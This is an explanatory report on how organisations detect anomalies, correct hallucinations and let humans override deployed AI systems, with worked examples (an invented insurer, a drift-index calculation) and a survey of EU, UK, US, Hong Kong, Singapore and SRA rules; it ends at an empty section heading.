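# Human override, anomaly detection and hallucination correction in deployed AI systems

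## What can go wrong and what organisations must build

Human override, anomaly detection and hallucination correction are controls that organisations apply to artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use. An override is a person's decision to disregard, replace or reverse a system's output. Anomaly detection is the search for inputs, outputs or trends that differ from what people tested the system on or expect it to produce. Hallucination correction means finding and correcting false statements in AI-generated text. Public authorities, hospitals, employers and lenders use AI in decisions about benefits, diagnoses, recruitment and credit, and many companies let it answer customers directly. An error that nobody notices can therefore deprive someone of money, a job or proper treatment.

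Testing before release removes only some of these errors. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards body NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that testers mostly work in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do. An AI system's output also typically varies even when the input stays the same, so one good result is weak evidence of how the system will perform later. They propose continuing to measure after release whether the system works as intended, stays available, is secure and complies with the rules, as well as how people experience it and how it affects society at large. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they concluded that best practice and vocabulary in this field are both still at an early stage.

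Two organisations usually share the work. The provider develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). A firm that builds a system for its own use can be both. The division matters because the provider can usually change the model, while the deployer sees the actual cases and deals with the people affected.

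### Systems that score and systems that write

Predictive and generative systems fail differently. A predictive system takes a record and returns a score or a category, such as the probability that a scan shows a haemorrhage, while a generative system takes a request and returns something new, most often text.

In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades on the basis of each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds fared worst, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions. Teachers can predict too generously, so the 40% is not an error rate. But a rule that fits a group reasonably well can be badly wrong about one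 member of it, and the resulting grade gives no sign of the mistake. Scoring systems typically have this weakness, whether or not they use AI.

*For CX leaders evaluating AI vendors* (RG, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's customer chatbot invented a refund policy and the airline had to pay for it. Anyone with the real policy could have checked the chatbot's statement, but customers usually don't have it, and false text reads as smoothly as true text. Specialists fall for such text too. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) describes two cases. The New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality, and a reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI tool had invented.

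A deployer can check generated text claim by claim if it has something reliable to check against. To check a score, it often has to wait for the true outcome or look for patterns across many cases.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a generative model that is false or unsupported by the sources the model was given. Models hallucinate partly because they fill gaps in their training data with plausible text. The usual division of hallucinations into two kinds comes from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), and a later survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), also uses it.

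Huang and colleagues call an answer a faithfulness hallucination if it contradicts what the user supplied, ignores the user's instruction, or contains steps that contradict one another. In one of their examples, the supplied passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in "mountain ranges". A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts, such as when a model's answer about Thomas Edison's achievements credits him with the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's.

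Whether a sentence is a hallucination can depend on which source takes priority. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate this with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering would call it correct.

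Their solution makes the choice explicit. The evaluator first names a reference *W*, the body of facts that counts as true for the task, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. The evaluator then splits the answer *y* into its separate factual claims, *C*(*y*). Given the user's input *x*, each claim *c* gets a truth value *T*(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination exactly when *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim in *C*(*y*).

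In their example, a news article reports revenue of $2.1 billion against an expected $2.3 billion. A summary stating that the company "exceeded analyst expectations" with $2.1 billion gets the revenue right but the comparison wrong, and that one false claim is enough for the summary to count as a hallucination. When a model names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature (it was Jon Fosse), there is no supplied text to check the answer against, so the official prize records serve as the reference.

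Liu and colleagues do not automatically count a claim of unknown status as a hallucination. Older work on summarisation was stricter and counted anything the source did not support, even if it was true. The stricter definition is safer for a company that answers customers, because a statement about cover that the policy documents do not support is a promise nobody at the company decided to make.

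Two narrower definitions are also in use, and they change what an error rate means. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, regardless of whether it is factually correct. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the Paris games have taken place, the answer is wrong but is not a hallucination under this definition, because it matches the training data. This distinction is useful to model developers, since the remedy is fresh information rather than better training. But an outdated answer still misinforms a customer who acts on it, so a deployer has to count it as an error.

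In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose restricting "hallucination" to confident errors, so that "I don't know" never counts as one. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it that way. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. The distinction is worth adopting because an assistant that admits ignorance may fail to help the customer but doesn't mislead them. A deployer that counts both as hallucinations could see its "hallucination rate" rise because the assistant had become more honest.

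Many deployers have their system retrieve reference documents, such as policies or product pages, and pass them to the model with each question. Comparing the answer with those documents can expose a faithfulness error, but not an error in the documents themselves. If a page still lists an exclusion that the company dropped last year, an answer can follow the page exactly and still be false.

### Anomalies and overrides

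The European Commission's *Article 14*, the part of the AI Act on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to detect anomalies and override outputs. The Act's list of definitions, at least before an amendment in July 2026, does not include "anomaly", "override" or "hallucination", so their working meanings come from practice.

An anomaly can be a single odd input. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS attributes the failure to lighting and obstacles that were rare in the training data. An anomaly can also be a slow trend. NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook for handling AI risks, uses the word "drift" for shifts in a system's performance after deployment.

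Anomalies and errors overlap only partly. A system may handle a very unusual case correctly, and it may invent a refund policy in reply to an ordinary question, in an answer of normal length and tone. An organisation that watches only for unusual behaviour will miss many false answers, and one that checks only individual answers will be slow to notice a gradual decline in quality.

An organisation cannot count on the system to hand over the cases it handles badly. The EDPS lists the belief that it will among the common false assumptions about automated decisions. Even when a system registers high uncertainty, it will not pause the case and alert a person unless someone has built a mechanism to do so.

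An override changes a single output, as when a radiologist rewrites one report or a claims handler reverses one refusal. Stopping acts on the whole system and has to leave it in a safe state, where it does no further harm, such as a parked vehicle or a halted order queue.

### Approving each output, or supervising

"Human oversight" can describe two quite different jobs. A person may have to approve every output before it takes effect. Or the system may run by itself while a person watches and may step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approver a gate and the supervisor a switch. (The common jargon is "human in the loop" for the gate and "human on the loop" for the switch, though people use both loosely.)

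The person is a gate if outputs stop when they go home, and a switch if the system carries on without them. This difference can look small on paper. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 places a computer that acts "if the human approves" just one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Yet an absent person blocks the action under the approval rule and lets it through under the veto rule.

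Baum and Laux argue that a gate, where a person must approve every case, is often no safer than supervision. A reviewer who clicks "approve" every time without looking meets the requirement but protects nobody, whereas a supervisor with training, information and authority may catch the cases that matter. The argument shows that adding a person to the process is not a safeguard in itself, but it is conceptual and doesn't establish how often real reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

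A supervisor can change a decision only by acting before the output takes effect. Live supervision makes this possible, and it includes holding a batch of decisions overnight for checking, which only adds a delay. A supervisor who reads the logs each week can only improve future decisions. Some actions, such as emergency braking, happen too fast for a driver to veto, but a person can set the system's sensitivity in advance and revise it later.

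The same person often both runs a process and oversees it, which Baum and Laux regard as a design problem. Someone who runs a process all day is badly placed to judge it from outside. Baum and Laux suggest adding independent overseers elsewhere in the organisation to look at patterns rather than single cases.

### From detection to repair

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) shows how such layers fit together in a hospital where an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist provides real-time oversight by noticing a false alarm, judging it a risk to the patient and changing the report. A clinical safety officer provides systemic oversight by watching the totals for drift. A compliance officer can use patients' reports to demand retraining. Each follows the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and can pass a problem to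 another layer. If the false alarms cluster, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report to the vendor.

Extended to cover what happens after a mistake has reached someone, the loop becomes a chain of six tasks:

1. Detect: an automatic check or a monitoring tool puts a flag on an output that is probably wrong, or someone spots a worrying trend.
2. Route: the flagged case goes to a person who has the knowledge and the time to judge it.
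3. Review: that person compares the output with the evidence.
4. Override or stop: the person replaces the output or, if the fault is wider, halts the system.
5. Correct: staff fix the answer and then whatever produced it, which may be a document, an instruction or the model.
6. Repair the harm: the organisation tells the people affected, reverses what it can and pays compensation where it owes it.

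NIST's risk framework also covers much of the later part. In one item, as Mondaq reproduces it, NIST calls for plans that include "appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response, recovery". The fifth task covers two jobs that Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) distinguish in *Hallucinations in LLMs*: improving an output the model has already produced (mitigation), and changing the data or training so that fewer bad outputs arise (prevention). If an organisation only mitigates, it will see the same error again.

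Oversight can fail at detection, review or override, and strength at one stage does not make up for failure at another. If a detector misses a false answer, the reviewer never sees it. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the rating, so the weakness was in review. At Ofqual, the weakness was in override, because the external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

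Even together, these safeguards cannot make every system safe. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its designers have dealt with the risks. That seems right, but the checklist sets no threshold for "frequent", so a deployer with a mostly reliable system has to decide how much intervention is too much.

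### An invented insurer

The following example and its figures are invented. An insurer runs two AI systems. One is a predictive model that scores each incoming claim. The other is a generative customer assistant that answers policyholders' questions in writing.

The assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and 2% of them, or 200, contain a false statement. An answer with three false claims counts once. The figure does not measure severity either. One wrong answer may misstate the office's opening hours, while another tells a family that their policy covers a flood when it does not. The wrong answers are written in the same polite prose as the others, and nobody at the insurer knows on the day which ones they are.

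## What laws and regulators require

How much of that chain the insurer must build by law depends on where it operates and what each system does. The EU's AI Act requires oversight for a list of high-risk uses. Data protection law covers decisions about individuals, and its requirements depend heavily on whether a person took a real part in them. Financial and legal regulators hold firms responsible for what they tell clients, and a few now address AI-written text directly.

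The AI Act's list includes recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. If the insurer sells home insurance, its claims model and the assistant that answers customers' questions both appear to fall outside that wording. The EU's most detailed oversight rules would therefore probably not cover the assistant, which gives 200 false answers a day. The insurer would have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, from 2 August 2026 according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), but the Act would not oblige it to check the answers.

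### The five powers in Article 14

For systems on the list, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in a form that gives those people five powers, "as appropriate and proportionate", in the European Commission's published wording.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A manual alone is unlikely to be enough. A claims handler can't tell whether today's refusal rate is abnormal without knowing the usual rate, so the provider has to pass on its test results and the deployer needs a display that compares them with current figures.

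Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. This ability is hard to build because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. A warning on the screen or an hour of training might satisfy the wording, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and the article doesn't require the provider to show that reviewers resist the system's suggestions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interpret its output. A fraud score of 0.8 might mean that 80 of 100 similar claims turned out to be fraudulent, or it might only rank the claim against others. A handler who mistakes a ranking for a probability will refuse honest claims, so the provider has to explain the scale. For generated text, a reasonable equivalent would be a link from each statement to the passage that supports it, although Article 14 mentions only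 "interpretation tools and methods".

In any particular situation, the overseer may decide not to use the system, or may disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal is the hardest of these to design for. A button that replaces a score is enough if nobody has acted on the score yet, but if the system has already refused a claim and sent the letter, someone needs a way to reopen the claim and tell the customer.

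The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Cutting the power would not meet this requirement if it left payments half made.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider can have a person supervise the system (the switch described by Baum and Laux) instead of approving each output (the gate).

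Remote biometric identification systems pick people out at a distance, for example by matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests two independent checks, so having a colleague countersign the first person's verdict would add little. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exemption removes the second check where a mistake may do the most harm.

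### Who builds the controls

Under Article 14, the provider builds some oversight measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. For instance, a provider might build the override function and the stop procedure, and specify that the deployer should have a trained person on every shift and a second person to check a sample of refusals.

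The provider has to identify the deployer's oversight measures before it knows how many cases each reviewer will face. Article 26(2) partly addresses this by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Neither article sets a maximum caseload, but if a deployer gives each reviewer far too many cases, it has failed to support them, and a provider that shipped a working override button has still done its part.

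### Accuracy, and the missing word "hallucination"

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for which the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans. If a system goes on learning after release, the provider has to limit the risk that its own biased outputs become its future training material. (Separate duties cover the quality of training data.)

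The Act as adopted in 2024 does not use the word "hallucination". Article 14 refers to anomalies, but many false answers don't look anomalous. Article 15 fits better because a false statement is a failure of accuracy. If a recruitment tool's summary falsely says that a candidate was dismissed from a job, the tool's provider has a problem under Article 15.

But Article 15 doesn't set a number for "appropriate", and a declared average is little help in judging individual answers. If the insurer's assistant came under Article 15, its provider could truthfully declare that 98% of answers contain no false statement. That figure would help a buyer compare products, but a customer couldn't tell from it whether the answer about flood cover was one of the other 2%.

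### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but a week before that date the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education
- 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety legislation already covers

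The amendment also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission can instead set AI-specific safety requirements under the Machinery Regulation, so that regulation is the first place to check when designing a stop function for an industrial robot.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the people who operate their systems, but they no longer have to ensure that each person reaches a sufficient level. Lewis Silkin reads this as a duty to document training, but not to certify anyone's competence. The stricter Article 26(2) duty on competence remains for deployers of high-risk systems.

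Buyers should also check when a system went on sale. As adopted in 2024, the Act left most systems already on the market outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changed their design. An organisation that buys an older system may therefore have to ask for override and stop functions in its contract.

### Rules that turn on human involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and it covers the insurer whether or not its model is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a large claim would very likely have such an effect. An organisation may still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When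 relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018, which require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case in 2023. It held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 may therefore apply even if a person at the lender signs off on the final decision.

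The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how much the decision relied on profiling. The Act also lets organisations automate most significant decisions, provided that they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The new wording makes it harder for an organisation to pass off a rubber stamp as human involvement, but the organisation also has less reason to hide that it automated a decision.

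California is the most specific of the three. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Insurance claims are not on the list, but the definition of human involvement is useful anywhere. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
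- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

If any of these is missing, the business must notify people before it uses the technology and, with some exceptions, give them a way to opt out. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

The rules differ in how they treat a nominal approver. Suppose the insurer's model recommends refusing a claim. A handler who is trained and allowed to change any decision sees the score and the claimant's name, then approves the refusal without opening the file.

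On a literal reading of the GDPR, the decision was not solely automated, because a person took part. It was solely automated under the 2018 guidelines, because the handler ignored the relevant data. The UK test probably gives the same result, though "meaningful" is open to interpretation. California's definition leaves little doubt, because the handler could interpret the score and had the authority to depart from it but never reviewed anything else.

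If the AI Act's high-risk rules covered the model, the same handler could satisfy their oversight requirements. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override the model's output, and this handler can. Article 26(2) requires competence, training, authority and support, and the insurer could show records for all four. Neither provision specifies how often a reviewer must open a file. A different handler who read every file closely but needed a manager's permission to reverse a refusal would lack the authority that both California's definition and Article 26(2) require.

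An organisation covered by several of these rules would benefit from designing for California's definition, because it describes things an auditor can check. For example, an insurer can log whether a handler opened a file. Establishing whether the handler thought about the file is harder and requires testing the reviewers.

### Regulators that address generated text

For some uses of AI, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) requires the firms it licenses, such as asset managers and brokers, to check whether a generated sentence is true before a customer reads it. None of the rules described so far requires this. The requirement is in a circular dated 12 November 2024, which took effect immediately.

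A circular from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) names hallucination as a risk and warns firms about products marketed as eliminating it, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024). Firms that buy such products should assess their reliability, since the products have limitations.

The SFC generally treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk. For these uses, a firm must have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. It must also test whether differently worded prompts with the same meaning produce different answers, and tell users in every session that they are dealing with AI and that the output may be wrong. The firm must keep testing and monitoring the model even when a person reviews the output.

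This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and it is burdensome at high volume. If the insurer's assistant came under such a rule, someone would have to read all 10,000 answers a day to find the 200 wrong ones. The SFC seems to have recognised this problem. Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) notes that there may be flexibility on human review, depending on the use, and A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI language models* gives communications surveillance as an example of an activity where a blanket requirement may be impractical. That exception makes sense for an internal tool that scans thousands of messages, but it would be much harder to defend for advice that a client will act on.

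Under the circular, a firm that fine-tunes a model, connects it to reference documents or adds a content filter must meet the SFC's requirements for model development, according to Clifford Chance. A firm that only adjusts the basic settings of an off-the-shelf product doesn't have to meet them, but it must still monitor the product. Where practicable, the people who validate and approve a model should not be its developers. Firms must test the whole process from the user's question to the final answer, including document retrieval, because a sound model can still give a false answer if the system retrieves the wrong page.

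A circular is guidance on duties that licensed firms already have, and the SFC promised a pragmatic approach to firms that need time to adapt. In a later circular on AI-enabled cyberattacks, the SFC reminded firms to cover AI-specific security risks in their incident response plans, according to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

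Singapore's approach is broader and slower. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines for all financial institutions. They cover every form of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An insurer there would therefore have to consider both its claims model and its assistant. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations: clear accountability for oversight, management of risks across the AI life cycle and from third-party AI, and measures in proportion to the risk.

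Financial institutions in Singapore can phase in the guidelines on AI risk management. According to Tan (2026), *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, they should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* says the 2027 requirements cover oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 requirements cover life cycle controls and capability. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management among the life cycle controls in the November 2025 draft. An institution could therefore have a board-approved AI policy a year before it has to have the controls that catch wrong answers. This order is defensible because someone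 has to decide which systems matter most, but it delays the benefit to customers.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it. MAS guidelines do not carry penalties themselves, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when assessing the firm's risk. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

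Solicitors in England and Wales face a rule that is more about responsibility than procedure. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA, 2026) updated its supervision guidance on 12 June after a Court of Appeal ruling on what unqualified staff may do in litigation. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that, under a new passage on AI, firms may use AI tools to support supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work produced.

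The SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance creates no new standards, but it describes having supervision arrangements on paper as "necessary but not sufficient". Its advice on checking people's work is also useful for checking a machine's. For example, a supervisor who sees only a sample of a junior's work should see some that the junior did not ask them to look at. A firm that reviews only the outputs its AI tool marks as doubtful makes the mistake this advice is meant to prevent.

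In August the SRA followed with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which deals with hallucinations at length. Under the notice, solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable. It cites *Ayinde*, a 2025 judgment about lawyers who had put false citations before the court. The court said it would probably be appropriate to refer such lawyers to their regulator, and blaming the AI tool would be no defence. Supervisors can also be in breach if they miss a junior's false citation. Solicitors who do not have proper regard to the notice risk disciplinary action.

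The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. The reports are not findings, and they cover only what somebody noticed, so they are a poor measure of how often solicitors rely on invented material.

Under the SRA's rule, a solicitor who signs a document without reading it is responsible for every false citation in it. The SRA doesn't prescribe a review step, so a firm can't comply by performing one for show. But the rule gives firms little help in deciding how to check, and a client may learn that the checking was poor only after the case has gone wrong.

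### NIST's voluntary framework

The most widely cited guide to these controls in the United States is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. It is not binding by itself, and organisations can adopt all or part of it. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 companion document on generative AI lists hallucination as a separate risk, which it calls "confabulation".

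A voluntary framework can have legal effect when a contract or statute refers to it. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI document or a comparable framework. For the insurer, NIST's guidance is mainly of practical use, because it covers monitoring, override and recovery for systems that the EU's high-risk list leaves out.

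| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must build or do | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers for the measures left to them | Means to monitor, interpret, override and stop; two-person check for remote biometric identification | Yes | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (in products) |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy and robustness; declared accuracy metrics | Yes | Same as Article 14 |
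| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Yes | Same as Article 14 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant, solely automated decisions about people | A permitted ground for automating; in most cases human intervention and a way to contest | Yes | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest | Yes | February 2026 |
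| California's automated decision rules | Businesses under the state's privacy law that use such technology for listed decisions | Real human review, or else notice and usually an opt-out | Yes | 1 January 2026; existing uses by 1 January 2027 |
| SFC circular, Hong Kong | Licensed securities and futures firms | Testing and monitoring; for high-risk uses, human fact-checking before output reaches the user | Guidance on binding duties | 12 November 2024 |
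| MAS guidelines, Singapore | All financial institutions | Oversight and risk systems first, then life cycle controls | No direct penalty; MAS can weigh compliance | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
| SRA guidance and warning notice | Solicitors and law firms in England and Wales | Effective supervision; verified citations; an accountable individual | Guidance on binding duties | 12 June and 17 August 2026 |
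| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Processes to govern, map, measure and manage risk | Voluntary | January 2023; generative AI document July 2024 |

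## Monitoring a running system for abnormal behaviour

People must notice that an AI system has gone wrong before they can override or correct it. Staff or software monitor for this by routinely recording figures about the running system and comparing them with figures from a time when it seemed to work. The figures can describe the system's inputs, outputs or accuracy, the complaints it attracts, or how often people override it.

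*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 image-analysis algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails IT staff about technical failures, such as a computer running out of memory. Each week the team looks at run counts, failure rates and the properties of incoming scans. For four of the algorithms, radiologists can mark a result as accepted, rejected or in need of rework. These marks give the team only a rough idea of how often people override the output, because radiologists can also use a result without marking it. Anyone who spots an error can file a ticket, and once a year the team reviews each algorithm with its users.

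The crudest of these signals, the weekly run count, turned out to be very useful. It fell to zero for two algorithms, in one case because staff had changed the description of a type of scan and the routing software no longer recognised it. The algorithms produced no output, so there were no wrong results to notice. Before the team stepped up its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such faults from radiologists who were waiting for results.

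The team took longer to explain another fault, in which an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing. Each ticket seemed to describe a unique case until the annual review, when the team pooled the failures and traced them to very large images and very thin slices, which a new type of scanner often produced. The monthly failure rate had climbed through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% and showed little sign of the problem.

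Complaints and override rates are harder to interpret. A participant in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues summarise warned that people either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A customer whom the insurer's assistant has misinformed about flood cover has no reason to complain until there is a flood. Override rates may rise because the model has got worse or because a stricter reviewer has joined the team, and may fall because the model has improved or because reviewers have stopped checking its output.

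### Accuracy figures arrive late

Accuracy is the most important measure of a deployed model, but it is usually the last to become available. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues give the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over the next year. If the model is right, about five will default, but the lender has to wait 12 months to count them. By then it may have approved many more loans with the same model.

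Operators never learn the true outcome of some decisions. If an insurer rejects an honest claim as fraudulent and the claimant gives up, the insurer's records will show that it prevented a fraud.

Acting on a prediction can also make a useful model look inaccurate. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines this problem in hospitals. When a doctor sees a warning and prevents the predicted crisis by treating the patient, the warning counts as a false alarm.

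### Measuring drift

While they wait for outcomes, banks check whether this month's applicants still resemble the people on whom they built the model. The usual measure is the population stability index. An analyst divides the scores (or any single input, such as income) into bands and compares the share of cases in each band with the share expected from the original data:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

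Suppose the insurer expected its claims model to put 50% of claims in the low band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high band. This month the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.560 | 0.0839 |
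| **Index** | | | | | **about 0.14** |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. Both bands moved by 15 points, but the high band contributes more because it started smaller and grew by three quarters.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, gives a common rule of thumb that a change is very slight below 0.1, minor from 0.1 to 0.2, and significant above 0.2. Many credit analysts set the upper threshold at 0.25 instead. The insurer's change is modest by either standard. But if a person investigates every high-scoring claim, the investigators now have 75% more work per thousand claims.

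The cut-offs are conventions, and du Pisanie and colleagues note that they are hard to justify statistically. One reason is that they ignore sample size. With three bands and only 50 claims, chance would push the index above 0.1 in about one sample in twelve. With 10,000 claims, an index of 0.001 would be statistically significant, though the shift would be too small to matter in practice. The insurer would do better to decide how large a shift would change its workload or its refusals, and set its cut-off there.

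The index also does not show whether scores rose or fell. A shift from 35/30/35 to 50/30/20 would again give about 0.14, so someone has to look at the bands to find the direction.

It also doesn't show what caused the change. A storm, a fraud ring or a redesigned claim form could produce the insurer's figures. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender runs credit checks on the whole population for marketing. This adds an enquiry to everyone's file, so a model that treats enquiries as a warning sign rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

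They also warn against watching only the average prediction, because two inputs can drift in ways that offset each other. Checking each input separately solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the inputs look the same and now mean something different, for instance because fraudsters have learned what an honest claim looks like. That kind of change can be detected only from outcomes.

### Unfamiliar single inputs

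A single strange claim barely changes an index that covers thousands of claims, so it needs a separate check. The Mayo Clinic's software uses a simple one that raises an alert when it encounters a new category, such as an unknown scanner model, or a number outside the range seen before.

Range checks test each value separately, so they miss unusual combinations. A claim for roof repairs is ordinary and so is a claim from a ground-floor flat, but a claim for roof repairs from a ground-floor flat warrants review. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary records and rebuild them, can catch such cases. It rebuilds unfamiliar records badly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score.

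Someone still has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alert. *Mathematical and Algorithmic Advances in Machine Learning for Statistical Process Control*, a review of these methods, advises against the textbook limit of three standard deviations above the mean, because anomaly scores usually have a long tail of high values. A better approach is to score a batch of normal cases and set the limit from the results. If the insurer can tolerate alerts on 1% of normal claims, it sets the limit at the score that 99% of normal claims fall below.

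### Where to set the alarm

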